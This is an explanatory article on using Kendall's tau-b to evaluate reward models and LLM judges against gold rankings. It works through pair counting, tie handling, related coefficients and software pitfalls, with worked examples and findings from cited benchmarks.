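# Kendall's tau-b as a measure of reward models and LLM judges

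## Judges, gold rankings and the counting of pairs

Kendall's tau-b is a rank correlation coefficient between −1 and +1 that measures how closely two rankings of the same items agree, allowing for ties in either ranking. The statistician Maurice Kendall published the original coefficient, tau, in 1938 and the version that corrects for ties in 1945. AI researchers now use tau-b to check automatic evaluators such as reward models and LLM judges. They have the evaluator rank several responses to the same prompt, then compare its ranking with one they trust.

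A reward model is a model that gives a response a numerical score. Developers usually make one, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe, by copying a language model and training the copy on preference data: people see a prompt with two responses and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the scores r₁ and r₂ so that they predict these choices through the Bradley–Terry model,

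P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r₁) gives 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)), so the prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would change none of the predictions. A score of 3.2 therefore means little on its own. The training data provide information about which of two responses to the same prompt scores higher, and by how much.

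An LLM judge is a language model prompted to do similar work. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two basic forms. In the first, the model reads a question and two answers and either names the better one or declares a tie. In the second, it grades a single answer. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a third, in which the model ranks a whole list. The first form gives a verdict on a pair directly, and the other two give one when we compare two answers' grades or places in the list. Where the difference between reward models and LLM judges does not matter, "judge" covers both.

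### What depends on a judge

The most consequential use of judges is in training. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained language models with a now common form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the judge scored them. The training signal for each response was its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Because this signal depends on how a response scores relative to the others for the same prompt, a judge that orders the eight wrongly pushes the model in the wrong direction. Developers also use judges for best-of-n selection, which needs no training. They generate n responses to a prompt and keep the one the judge scores highest. Many published comparisons of language models also use judges' verdicts, which researchers combine into a win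 rate or a league table.

A judge's mistakes carry over into all of these. Liu and colleagues treated one strong model's scores as correct, trained smaller judges to imitate it, and then trained language models on the smaller judges' scores. When a judge gave its score without first writing out its reasoning, the language models' scores from that judge kept rising while their scores from the strong model began to fall.

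A judge's ranking of models can also be unreliable. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judge models re-evaluate 4,000 contests from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The contests involved nine language models, which make 36 pairs. Two of the judges, both cheap models, produced a ranking that reversed only two of those pairs relative to the ranking from human votes, for a tau-b of 0.89. The judge that agreed least with the votes reversed fifteen, for a tau-b of 0.17. Han and Kim point out that agreeing with Arena voters is not the same as being right. Still, someone with only one judge's ranking and no human votes could not tell how closely it matched the human ranking.

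Some judge errors have little to do with the quality of the responses. Zheng and colleagues found that judges tended to favour whichever answer came first and could be misled by padding. Chen and colleagues gave eight judge set-ups the same pairs of creative writing in both orders. The most consistent set-up picked the same position both times, and so reversed its preference, on 10.6% of pairs; the least consistent did so on 78.7%.

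The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a language model with it and measure how good the result is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) describes this as ideal but prohibitively expensive, and most researchers instead compare the reward model's verdicts with verdicts they already trust. Testing an evaluator in this way is called meta-evaluation, and the practice is older than LLM judges. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) reports that an annual machine-translation workshop had by then spent more than ten years checking automatic quality scores against human ones.

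### Sorting the pairs

Checking a judge with tau-b requires a prompt, several responses to it, the judge's score for each response, and a gold ranking. The gold ranking is the trusted order of the responses. It comes from human annotators or from automatic checks, such as running a program against a set of tests.

Anyone who reports agreement with a gold ranking has to say whose ratings it came from, because a judge can agree with one group of people much more than with another. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge's scores on 1,600 news summaries with ratings from two groups. The Pearson correlation was about 0.55 with the three experts and 0.04 with the five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers were not rating at random, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings predicted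 the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did. Narayanan had only one dataset, and the two groups had worked under different procedures, so the cause of the difference is unknown.

Suppose now that a prompt asks for a short program and that the gold ranking comes from ten hidden tests. Response W passes all ten, X and Y pass seven each, and Z passes two. An LLM judge, which has not run the tests, gives W and X 8 points each, Y 6 and Z 7. In general n responses make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so these four make six:

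| Pair | Better by the gold ranking | Higher score from the judge | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | W | neither | tied only by the judge |
| W and Y | W | W | concordant |
| W and Z | W | W | concordant |
| X and Y | neither | X | tied only in gold |
| X and Z | X | X | concordant |
| Y and Z | Y | Z | discordant |

A pair is concordant when the judge and the gold ranking put it in the same order, and discordant when they put it in opposite orders. A pair that either one ties is neither concordant nor discordant. It is a gold-only tie if only the gold ranking ties it, a judge-only tie if only the judge does, and a shared tie if both do. The example has C = 3 concordant pairs, D = 1 discordant pair, Tg = 1 gold-only tie, Tj = 1 judge-only tie and Tgj = 0 shared ties.

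If the judge gives X a 6 instead of an 8, X and Y become a shared tie, meaning they are tied in both the judge's scores and the gold ranking. The same change also makes W and X concordant and X and Z discordant. Each of the four responses belongs to three of the six pairs, so the pairs are not independent pieces of evidence.

The sorting uses only order. The judge was badly wrong to give Z a 7 when it had failed eight of ten tests, but a score of 6.1 would have produced the same table.

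Ties are common enough that three of the five kinds of pair deserve their own names. Two programs can both pass every test, and two good translations can both be free of errors. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, 53% of the pairs had equal human scores. On the judge's side, whole-number grades from 1 to 10 allow only ten values, whereas reward models usually produce long decimals that seldom coincide. Some researchers also create judge ties on purpose. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the answers swapped and recorded a tie if the two verdicts conflicted. Han and Kim followed a similar rule and recorded ties in 12% to 22% of contests, depending on the judge.

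### Pairwise accuracy and top-1 accuracy

The usual score for a judge is pairwise accuracy, the share of gold-decided pairs that the judge orders correctly. Gold-decided pairs are those the gold ranking does not tie. There are C + D + Tj of them, or five in the example. The judge orders three correctly and one incorrectly, and it ties the fifth, W and X. Researchers disagree on how much credit the judge should get for a tie like this.

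*IdeaReward* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which judges compare research proposals, gives half a point for a tie. The example then scores 3.5/5 = 0.70, its half-credit accuracy. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), which presents a judge that scores responses against a list of criteria, counts a tie as an error, so the same judgments would score 3/5 = 0.60. The choice matters most for judges that often tie. A judge that gave every response the same score would get 0.50 under the first rule, the same as tossing a coin, and 0 under the second.

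Chen and colleagues also change the denominator. They include all pairs, even those tied in the gold ranking, and count a shared tie as correct. In the example, this tie-aware accuracy is 3/6 = 0.50, since the judge separated X and Y, which the gold ranking ties. The same set of scores has now produced three different "accuracies", so a published figure is hard to interpret without its tie rule.

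Top-1 accuracy is how often the judge's highest-scored response is also the gold best. It is the main score in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which gives each prompt one correct response and three incorrect ones, except in one special subset. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% for two responses, which leaves more room between chance and a strong judge. Xin and colleagues report top-1 accuracy for sets of four proposals and split the point when responses tie for the highest score. If the gold best is one of k tied responses, the judge gets 1/k. Response W in the example ties with X for first place, so the judge would get one half.

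Top-1 accuracy is usually well below pairwise accuracy because the chance level is lower and the task is harder. In *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how reward models cope with diverse preferences, the best scalar reward model reached 69.97% on pairs and 49.16% on picking the best response. The two measures can also rank judges differently. Xin and colleagues built 285 sets of four proposals from peer reviews. On these, the language model Qwen3.8-27B and a specialised evaluator called InternAgent had similar pairwise accuracy, at 60.5% and 60.0%, but InternAgent put the best proposal first in 36.6% of sets and Qwen in 32.1%. That gap is only about thirteen sets, so luck may explain some of it. A real gap of this sort is possible, though, because top-1 accuracy doesn't depend on how a judge orders the other three proposals.

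### One pair per prompt

Many benchmarks have only two responses per prompt, one better and one worse. In *RewardBench*, the best known of these, each item consists of a prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Accuracy is the share of items in which the judge scores the chosen response higher.

When each prompt has only two responses, tau-b adds nothing to accuracy. Tau-b is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs (C − D), scaled by the numbers of pairs that each side leaves untied. With a single untied pair, it can only be +1 (concordant) or −1 (discordant). If the judge ties the two responses, tau-b is undefined because the calculation divides by zero. Averaged over many prompts without ties, tau-b equals twice the accuracy minus one. For example, a judge that is right on 80 prompts out of 100 and wrong on 20 has an accuracy of 0.8 and a mean tau-b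 of (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) derives the same identity for rankings of any length without ties.

Three responses form three pairs, so without ties tau-b can be +1, +1/3, −1/3 or −1. It can therefore distinguish a ranking with one pair in the wrong order from one that is fully reversed. By the identity just given, however, tau-b and pairwise accuracy still carry the same information about a prompt when its ranking has no ties, whatever the number of responses. Ties break this equivalence, and they are harder to avoid in longer lists. For example, eleven responses scored on a ten-point scale must include at least one tie.

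Longer lists are also closer to training, where a judge has to order a whole group of responses at once. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *IF-RewardBench* for a benchmark that averages 7.14 responses per prompt and scores judges' rankings by tau-b. With such data, the choice between tau-b and accuracy matters, and researchers need to know when tau-b is the right summary of a judge and what they must report beside it.

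## Calculating tau-b and reading the result

Once every response has a gold score and a score from the judge, calculating tau-b only requires counting pairs and dividing. Deciding how to get the judge's scores is harder, because many judges don't produce a list of them.

### From judge output to scores

Tau-b can be calculated directly from a reward model's scores or from the grades of an LLM judge that marks one response at a time. Wen and colleagues gave the judge a checklist of the prompt's requirements and asked it to decide whether the response met each one. The grade was the share of requirements met, so a response that met three out of five got 0.6. A judge that ranks a whole list produces positions instead, and position 1 is the best place, while a score of 1 is usually a bad one. The main risk is forgetting to reverse one of the lists, which gives a tau-b of the right size with the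 wrong sign.

Pairwise verdicts must first be converted into scores. The simplest way is to have the judge compare every pair of responses and give each response one point for a win and half a point for a tie. Chen and colleagues show the judge each pair in both orders and average the two results, which reduces the effect of position. A response that wins in one order and loses in the other gets half a point. If the judge never declares a tie and its verdicts are consistent, the n responses score n − 1, n − 2 and so on down to 0, and the scores reproduce the judge's order exactly.

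*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) describes a way to rank models without comparing every pair. The judge compares each model only with one fixed opponent, the anchor, and the models' win rates against it give the ranking. With 22 models and 750 prompts, this took 16,500 comparisons per judge, compared with 173,250 for all pairs. The method suits ranking models over many prompts, but it is less suited to ranking responses to a single prompt, because each response would get only one win, loss or tie against the anchor and most would end up tied with one another.

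Researchers also convert verdicts with rating systems. One option is to fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the verdicts at once. When the judge has compared every pair equally often, this gives the same order as counting wins, so the fit is worth the trouble mainly when some pairs have more verdicts than others. Another option, which Wen and colleagues used, is the Elo system from chess. It goes through the verdicts one by one and updates both ratings after each:

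new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. The expected result is 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400)), and K sets the size of the steps.

None of these methods can reproduce verdicts that form a cycle, such as when a judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Scoring X above Y and Y above Z forces X above Z. Counting wins ties the three responses at one win each, and Bradley–Terry also gives them equal strengths. Elo, however, gives a strict ranking that depends on the order of the comparisons. If all three start at 1500 with K = 32, and the verdicts arrive in the order listed, X finishes on 1498.5, Y on 1500.7 and Z on 1500.8. If the gold ranking is X, Y, Z, the judge was right on two pairs out of three, yet the Elo ranking is fully reversed and tau-b is −1. If the same three verdicts start with Z against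 X instead, tau-b is +1/3.

Averaging Elo ratings over many random orders removes most of this effect, and counting wins avoids it altogether. Win counts also reveal cycles. When every pair has a decisive verdict, two responses can have equal win counts only if the verdicts contain a cycle. Methods such as HodgeRank split a set of comparisons into a part consistent with a ranking and a cyclic remainder.

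With plenty of data, the choice of conversion usually matters little. In *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling*, Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues (2026) had 20 language models attempt the problems of four mathematics competitions 80 times each and ranked the models with 72 methods, including Elo, Bradley–Terry and several voting rules. The other methods had a mean tau-b of 0.93 to 0.95 with the ranking by average accuracy, depending on the competition. A few voting rules did much worse, with minimum values between 0.68 and 0.79. With only one attempt per problem, even the best method reached just 0.78 to 0.86. The data were right-or-wrong results on maths problems, not a judge's opinions, but a judge that sees each pair of responses once is much closer to the single-attempt case.

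The handling of disagreement between judges also affects the correlation. *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that pooled verdicts from several language models into Elo ratings and recorded a draw unless a set share of the models agreed. Thresholds of 90% and 100% produced many draws and only moderate correlations with an expert ranking. A threshold of 75% correlated substantially better, presumably because a draw discards the majority's verdict.

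Wen and colleagues' results show how much a judge's tau-b can depend on the judging method. The language model GLM-4.6 reached 0.42 when it worked through the checklist and 0.27 when it compared whole responses in pairs. The checklist probably explains much of that gap, since the judge doesn't have to find the requirements in the prompt itself. Repeating the checklist judgments five times and taking the majority raised GLM-4.6's tau-b from 0.42 to 0.48, but raised that of another model, Qwen-3-32B, only from 0.285 to 0.296. A published tau-b therefore measures a judge together with its instructions and scoring rule.

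### A worked example

Suppose five responses, P to T, have gold scores of 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1, and an LLM judge gives them 9, 9, 7, 8 and 5. Five responses make ten pairs. In the table, a sign of +1 means the first response in the pair has the higher score, −1 means the second does, and 0 means they tie.

| Pair | Gold scores | Judge's scores | Gold sign | Judge's sign | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
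| P and Q | 4, 3 | 9, 9 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| P and R | 4, 3 | 9, 7 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| P and S | 4, 2 | 9, 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| P and T | 4, 1 | 9, 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Q and R | 3, 3 | 9, 7 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Q and S | 3, 2 | 9, 8 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Q and T | 3, 1 | 9, 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| R and S | 3, 2 | 7, 8 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| R and T | 3, 1 | 7, 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| S and T | 2, 1 | 8, 5 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

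A product of +1 marks a concordant pair and −1 a discordant one, so C = 7 and D = 1. The judge alone ties P and Q, and the gold ranking alone ties Q and R, so Tj = 1 and Tg = 1. The number of gold-decided pairs is G = C + D + Tj = 9, and the number of judge-decided pairs is J = C + D + Tg = 9. Then

tau-b = (C − D) / √(G × J) = (7 − 1) / √(9 × 9) = 6/9 ≈ 0.67.

Kendall's original coefficient, now called tau-a, has the same numerator but divides by all ten pairs, which gives 6/10 = 0.60. Comparing the gold list with itself shows why he later corrected it. Nine pairs are concordant and one is tied in both lists, so tau-a is 0.9 even though the lists are identical. Tau-b divides by √(9 × 9) instead and gives 1.

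### Where the square root comes from

The denominator can look like an arbitrary patch, but it follows from treating tau-b as an ordinary correlation. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, sets out the reasoning, which Kendall based on an observation by the statistician Henry Daniels. Write a for the gold sign of a pair and b for the judge's sign, as in the table. Then

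tau-b = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²),

where each sum runs over all the pairs. The products ab are +1 for concordant pairs, −1 for discordant pairs and 0 for any tie, so Σab = C − D. Squaring a sign turns −1 into +1 and leaves 0 alone, so Σa² simply counts the pairs that the gold ranking does not tie, which is G. In the same way Σb² = J. Putting these in gives the formula for tau-b.

This expression has the same form as the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it lies between −1 and +1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. It also equals the Pearson correlation between the two lists of signs if we list every pair in both directions. Pearson's formula subtracts each list's mean, but both means are zero here because if (P, Q) contributes +1, then (Q, P) contributes −1. In the example, listing each pair in both directions doubles the sums to 12 and 18, and 12/√(18 × 18) is again 0.67.

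Tau-b can also be read as the geometric mean of two figures, with a minus sign when both are negative. The first, (C − D)/G, is the judge's net success on the pairs that the gold ranking doesn't tie. The second, (C − D)/J, is its net success on the pairs that the judge doesn't tie. For example, two programs pass a test and two fail, and a reward model gives all four different scores, with both passing programs on top. All four pairs of a passing and a failing program are concordant, so the first figure is 4/4 = 1. The reward model also separates the two passing programs from each other, and likewise the two failing ones, so the second figure is 4/6 ≈ 0.67. Tau-b is √(1 × 0.67) ≈ 0.82. Swapping the judge and the gold ranking only swaps the two figures, so tau-b stays the same.

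Since the formula uses only signs, a researcher with pairwise verdicts could also skip the scores and put the verdicts straight into the b column. The cycle of X, Y and Z would count as two pairs right and one wrong, for a value of 1/3. This value is not strictly a correlation between rankings, because the judge has not produced a ranking.

### Reading the value

Without ties, tau-b is twice the pairwise accuracy minus 1, so a value of 0.6 means that 80% of the pairs are in the right order. For *LEXRUBRIC*, a benchmark of legal questions, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ranked 18 language models with one judge and then with others. The ranking from GLM-5.1 agreed with the original on 98.69% of the 153 pairs of models, all but two, which gives a tau-b of 0.974 (2 × 0.9869 − 1). Legal experts also ranked six of the models, and on average they agreed with the original judge on 90% of pairs, for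 a tau-b of 0.80.

If two rankings have no ties, D is also the smallest number of swaps between neighbours that turns one ranking into the other. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so a tau-b of 0.5 means D = 7, and it would take at least seven such swaps to make the judge's ranking match the reference ranking.

A tau-b of zero means there are as many concordant pairs as discordant ones. Unrelated scores give zero on average, but tau-b varies widely from prompt to prompt when there are few responses. A judge that ordered three responses at random would get +1 on one prompt in six.

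Tau-b equals +1 only if both rankings have the same order and the same ties, as Vigna proves. The reward model that put both passing programs above both failing ones reversed no pairs but still got 0.82. When the gold ranking has many ties and the judge has few, the best possible tau-b can be well below 1.

Human performance also helps show what tau-b is attainable. Wen and colleagues asked people who had not helped make their gold annotations to work through the same checklists, and these people reached a tau-b of 0.755. The best language model, Gemini-3-Pro, reached 0.609. None of the dedicated reward models exceeded 0.2, but they had no checklist and scored whole responses. It is fairer to compare them with language models that also judged whole responses, the best of which, Gemini-3-Flash, reached 0.513. Wen and colleagues give no human figure for that task.

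Every pair counts equally in tau-b, whether it involves the best responses or the worst. Vigna shows that this can be misleading in long lists. Ranking the roughly four million pages of English Wikipedia by number of incoming links and by Google's PageRank produces almost the same top twenty, yet the tau between the two rankings is only 0.75. By a common rule of thumb, a tau below 0.8 indicates considerable differences. Much of the disagreement is among obscure pages, and tau is 0.31 for those with one or two incoming links. Lists of eight responses have no such long tail, but confusing the two worst responses still lowers a judge's tau-b as much as confusing the two best.

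Tau-b depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling a judge's scores or taking their logarithms doesn't change it. Neither does any other rescaling that keeps larger scores larger and equal scores equal. The tau-b values of a judge that grades out of 10 and one that grades out of 100 are therefore directly comparable.

Tau-b does not measure margins or calibration. A reward model that gives the better response a 51% chance of winning and one that gives it 99% get the same tau-b, although at most one of them can be well calibrated. Margins can matter in training. Suppose two judges score the same three responses 3, 2, 1 and 100, 2, 1. Both rank the responses in the same order, but the training method that Liu and colleagues used standardises scores within each group, so the middle response gets a signal of 0 from the first judge and −0.70 from the second. The second judge's scores push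 the model away from the middle response almost as strongly as from the worst, which gets −0.72.

### Pearson and Spearman

Researchers who want to take margins into account often use the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely a plot of the judge's scores against the gold scores follows a straight line. It is the covariance of the two lists of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks instead of scores, with tied responses sharing the average of the places they occupy. For the five responses in the worked example, Pearson's correlation is 0.81, Spearman's is 0.76 and tau-b is 0.67. Because the three measures can give different values for the same judgments, comparing one judge's Spearman correlation with another's tau-b would be a mistake.

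Deutsch and colleagues use two hypothetical automatic metrics to illustrate how tau-b, Pearson's correlation and Spearman's correlation differ. The first metric has a linear but noisy relationship with the human scores, so it often puts neighbouring items in the wrong order. The second puts every item in the right order, but its scores rise along a curve. Pearson's correlation is much higher than tau-b for the noisy metric and much lower for the curved one. Spearman's is close to Pearson's for the noisy metric and close to tau-b for the curved one.

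Pearson's correlation can be well below 1 even when a judge orders every response correctly, if its scores don't have a straight-line relationship with the gold scores. If the gold scores are 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 and a reward model gives 1000, 4, 3, 2 and 1, tau-b and Spearman's correlation are both 1, while Pearson's is 0.71. Extreme values can also inflate Pearson's correlation. When Deutsch and colleagues added one distant point, (100, 100), to their noisy metric, Pearson's correlation rose to 0.99, while Kendall's was 0.82. They recommend reporting the two together when a straight-line relationship matters as well as correct ordering.

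Spearman's correlation and tau-b usually lead to similar conclusions, but they weigh errors differently. Spearman's depends on the squares of the differences in rank, so one response far out of place lowers it more than several small errors do. With five responses and no ties, a judge that swaps two neighbours gets a tau-b of 0.8 and a Spearman's correlation of 0.9. If it instead moves the worst response to the top and leaves the rest in order, six of the ten pairs are still right, so tau-b is 0.2, while Spearman's correlation is 0. An advantage of tau-b is that its value translates directly into numbers of pairs.

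### Software, rounding and constant lists

For a handful of responses, a program can go through all the pairs. This becomes slow for long lists, because 20,000 responses make about 200 million pairs. The usual solution is an algorithm that William Knight published in 1966, which needs a number of steps proportional to n log n. It sorts the responses by gold score, ordering ties by the judge's score. It then sorts the result by the judge's score with merge sort, which repeatedly joins short sorted lists into longer ones. During this second sort, the algorithm counts how many swaps of neighbouring responses would be needed to produce the same order, and this number equals D.

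In the worked example, the first sort leaves the judge's scores in the order 9, 9, 7, 8, 5. Putting them in descending order takes one swap, of 7 and 8, so D = 1. Q and R are not wrongly counted as discordant, because the first sort placed the 9 before the 7. Ties are easy to count because equal scores are adjacent in a sorted list. Subtracting the two tied pairs and the one discordant pair from the ten pairs leaves C = 7.

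Most Python users rely on the function kendalltau in SciPy, a free library for scientific computing. It computes tau-b unless the user asks for another variant, tau-c, and it has no separate option for tau-a. It is fast for the same reason as Knight's algorithm, though it uses a different data structure. Two of its defaults can cause trouble:

- If the input is a table with one row per prompt, the function flattens it and returns a single correlation for all the responses together. To get one value per prompt, the user has to set the axis argument.
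- If a score is missing and recorded as "not a number", the result is "not a number" too. An option called "omit" leaves out the missing values instead.

The function also returns a p-value for the hypothesis that tau is zero. It can compute an exact p-value only when there are no ties.

If you write your own code, it matters how you count pairs tied in both lists. SciPy's formula adds pairs tied in only one of the lists to C + D. Hariri and colleagues start from the total number of pairs and subtract all those tied in a given list, including those tied in both. Both methods give the same G and J, but mixing them gives a wrong answer whenever the two lists share a tie.

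How a program stores and rounds scores can create or destroy ties. Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately, so 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. If one response earns 0.1 and 0.2 for two criteria and another earns 0.3 for one, the program will treat the first as better. Storing whole numbers of points, or rounding to a sensible number of decimals, prevents this. Coarser rounding can create ties and change the result considerably. If the judge in the worked example had used only odd grades and given S a 7 instead of an 8, R and S would tie. The one discordant pair would disappear, and tau-b would rise from 0.67 to 7/√(9 × 8) ≈ 0.82, although the grades would contain no new information about R and S.

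If a judge gives every response the same score, J = 0 and tau-b is undefined, just as it is for a single tied pair. It is also undefined if the gold ranking ties every response. Pearson's and Spearman's correlations don't solve this, because they are also undefined when either list is constant.

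## Handling tied scores

Judges rarely give every response the same score, but prompts with a few ties are common. How a coefficient counts those ties can determine which of two judges is rated higher.

### Where ties come from

Most ties in a judge's scores come from coarse scales. A judge that spread its grades evenly over five values would tie about one pair in five by chance. Uneven use of the scale makes ties more common. If a judge gives an 8 to half of all responses, about a quarter of pairs will be two 8s, before counting ties at other scores. Averaging several runs of the judge breaks many of these ties, although some of the new differences will be noise.

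Ties in gold scores often arise because the scores are calculated by counting translation errors. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe two ways human annotators score translations for WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark the errors, and each minor error generally costs 1 point and each major error 5. Two translations with one minor error each will tie, however different the errors are. A translation with five minor errors will also tie with one that has a single major error, although no annotator has judged them equally good. Under Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators also mark errors but then score the translation on a slider from 0 to 100. Exact ties should be rarer with ESA, but a difference of one or two points may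 mean very little.

Other gold ties reflect equal quality. In the 2022 English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues studied, most tied pairs were two error-free translations. Such pairs become more common as systems improve. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) found that the share of tied gold pairs ranged from 15% to 53% across the WMT test sets they examined. Gold rankings can also contain ties because the labels are only pass or fail, or because annotators could not compare two responses.

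### What each kind of tie does to tau-b

The formula is tau-b = (C − D) / √(G × J), where G = C + D + Tj and J = C + D + Tg. It leaves out shared ties. A gold-only tie increases J and a judge-only tie increases G, so both move tau-b towards zero.

Suppose a judge scores seven responses, which make 21 pairs. It orders 12 pairs correctly and 3 wrongly, and the other 6 are ties because four responses have equal scores in one or both rankings. If the judge and the gold ranking tie the same four responses, tau-b is 9/√(15 × 15) = 0.60, the same as if those 6 pairs were excluded. If only the gold ranking ties them, tau-b is 9/√(15 × 21) ≈ 0.51. If only the judge ties them, the two factors under the square root swap places and tau-b is again 0.51.

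Gold-only ties limit the tau-b of any judge that never ties. For such a judge, J is the total number of pairs, and tau-b is highest when the judge orders all G gold-decided pairs correctly. This maximum is the square root of the share of pairs that the gold ranking decides. If 15% of pairs were gold ties on every prompt, the maximum would be √0.85 ≈ 0.92. With 53%, it would be √0.47 ≈ 0.69. A reward model's tau-b can therefore be lower on one dataset than on another just because the first has more gold ties.

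A judge can raise a positive tau-b by predicting a tie correctly. If it stops separating two responses that the gold ranking ties, a gold-only tie becomes a shared one, J falls by one, and tau-b rises. Perrella and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that Kendall's coefficient penalises the prediction of ties but never rewards it, although shared ties are missing from the formula. The gain may still be too small.

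### Other coefficients

Statisticians and machine-translation researchers have proposed several other ways to count ties. The table applies them to five responses with gold scores of 3, 3, 3, 2 and 1, to which a judge gives 9, 9, 7, 8 and 7. Of the ten pairs, five are concordant and one is discordant. There are two gold-only ties, one judge-only tie and one shared tie, so G = 7 and J = 8. N is the number of pairs, n is the number of responses, and m is the number of different values in whichever list has fewer (here both have three).

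| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / N | 0.40 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √(G × J) | 0.53 |
| Tau-c | 2m(C − D) / (n²(m − 1)) | 0.48 |
| Goodman and Kruskal's gamma; WMT 2013 version | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.67 |
| Somers' D over gold-decided pairs; WMT 2014 version | (C − D) / G | 0.57 |
| Somers' D over judge-decided pairs | (C − D) / J | 0.50 |
| WMT 2010 version | (C − D − Tj) / G | 0.43 |
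| Tie-aware accuracy | (C + Tgj) / N | 0.60 |

Depending on the formula, the same judgments give values from 0.40 to 0.67, and most of these formulas have been called "Kendall's tau". Deutsch and colleagues list the three WMT versions, two of which are older coefficients. The 2013 version equals gamma, and the 2014 version equals one form of Somers' D.

Gamma, which Leo Goodman and William Kruskal introduced in 1954, leaves out every tied pair. This makes it the easiest of these measures to manipulate, because a judge can avoid errors by tying any difficult pair. If the judge in the example had given scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, separating only the worst response from the rest, gamma would be a perfect 1, while tau-b would be 4/√(7 × 4) ≈ 0.76. The 2010 version has the opposite bias, since it penalizes a tie made only by the judge as much as a reversed pair.

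Robert Somers proposed his D in 1962 for cases where one list is meant to predict the other. It leaves out pairs tied in one list and keeps pairs tied only in the other, so it has two forms. These are the two "net success" figures whose geometric mean is tau-b, which in the example is √(0.571 × 0.500) ≈ 0.53. The form over gold-decided pairs ignores gold ties, so a reward model that never ties can reach 1 on it. Reporting both forms shows whether a low tau-b comes from ties or from wrong orders. If C − D is close to G but well below J, the judge orders the gold-decided pairs almost perfectly, and its tau-b is lower mainly because it separates responses that the gold ranking ties.

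Alan Stuart introduced tau-c in 1953 to handle lists that have different numbers of possible values. The reward model that put both passing programs above both failing ones had a tau-b of 0.82, but its tau-c is 1. Such a ranking gets a tau-c of 1 only when the two groups are the same size. If three programs pass and one fails, a reward model that puts all three above the failing one gets 0.75. *Ties Matter* omits the factor of 2 from the formula, which halves the result.

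When no judge ties any responses to a prompt, tau-a, tau-b and Somers' D all rank the judges in the same order on that prompt, because they share the numerator C − D and each measure's denominator is the same for every judge. The choice between them matters most when some judges tie often and others seldom do, as when an LLM judge that grades out of 10 is compared with a reward model.

### The main objection to tau-b

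Deutsch and colleagues argue against tau-b using six translations whose human scores are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Two automatic metrics, called A and B here, score them as follows.

| | Scores | C | D | Tg | Tgj | Tau-b | Tie-aware accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| B | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Metric A reproduces all six ties in the annotators' scores but reverses one pair. Metric B correctly orders every pair that the annotators scored differently, but it gives different scores to the four translations they scored equally, which breaks all six ties. Tau-b is nearly the same for both metrics, because breaking the six ties lowers B's score about as much as reversing one pair lowers A's.

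Deutsch and colleagues therefore propose tie-aware accuracy, which counts "these two are equal" as a verdict that can be right or wrong. A gets 14 of the 15 pairs right, for an accuracy of 0.93, and B gets 9, for 0.60. This gap is appropriate when equal scores carry information. For example, if two translations are both perfect, a metric that scores one higher is wrong. Tau-b gives little weight to ties, even though they are the most common verdict in the data, at 53% of pairs.

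For best-of-n selection, B is the better judge on this prompt, even though its tie-aware accuracy is far lower than A's. Of the six translations, B gives its highest score to the one the annotators scored highest, while A picks the one they scored second.

Tie-aware accuracy is also hard to interpret on its own. A metric that gives every translation the same score predicts a tie for every pair, so its accuracy equals the share of gold ties. On the English–German data that would be 0.534, while the best real metric scored 0.605. A reader who assumes that 0.5 is chance level would badly misread both numbers. Any tie-aware accuracy should therefore be reported with the score of a constant metric.

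### Prompts without a value

Tau-b is undefined on a prompt when the judge gives every response the same score. Software often skips such prompts without a warning, so each judge's average may cover a different set of prompts.

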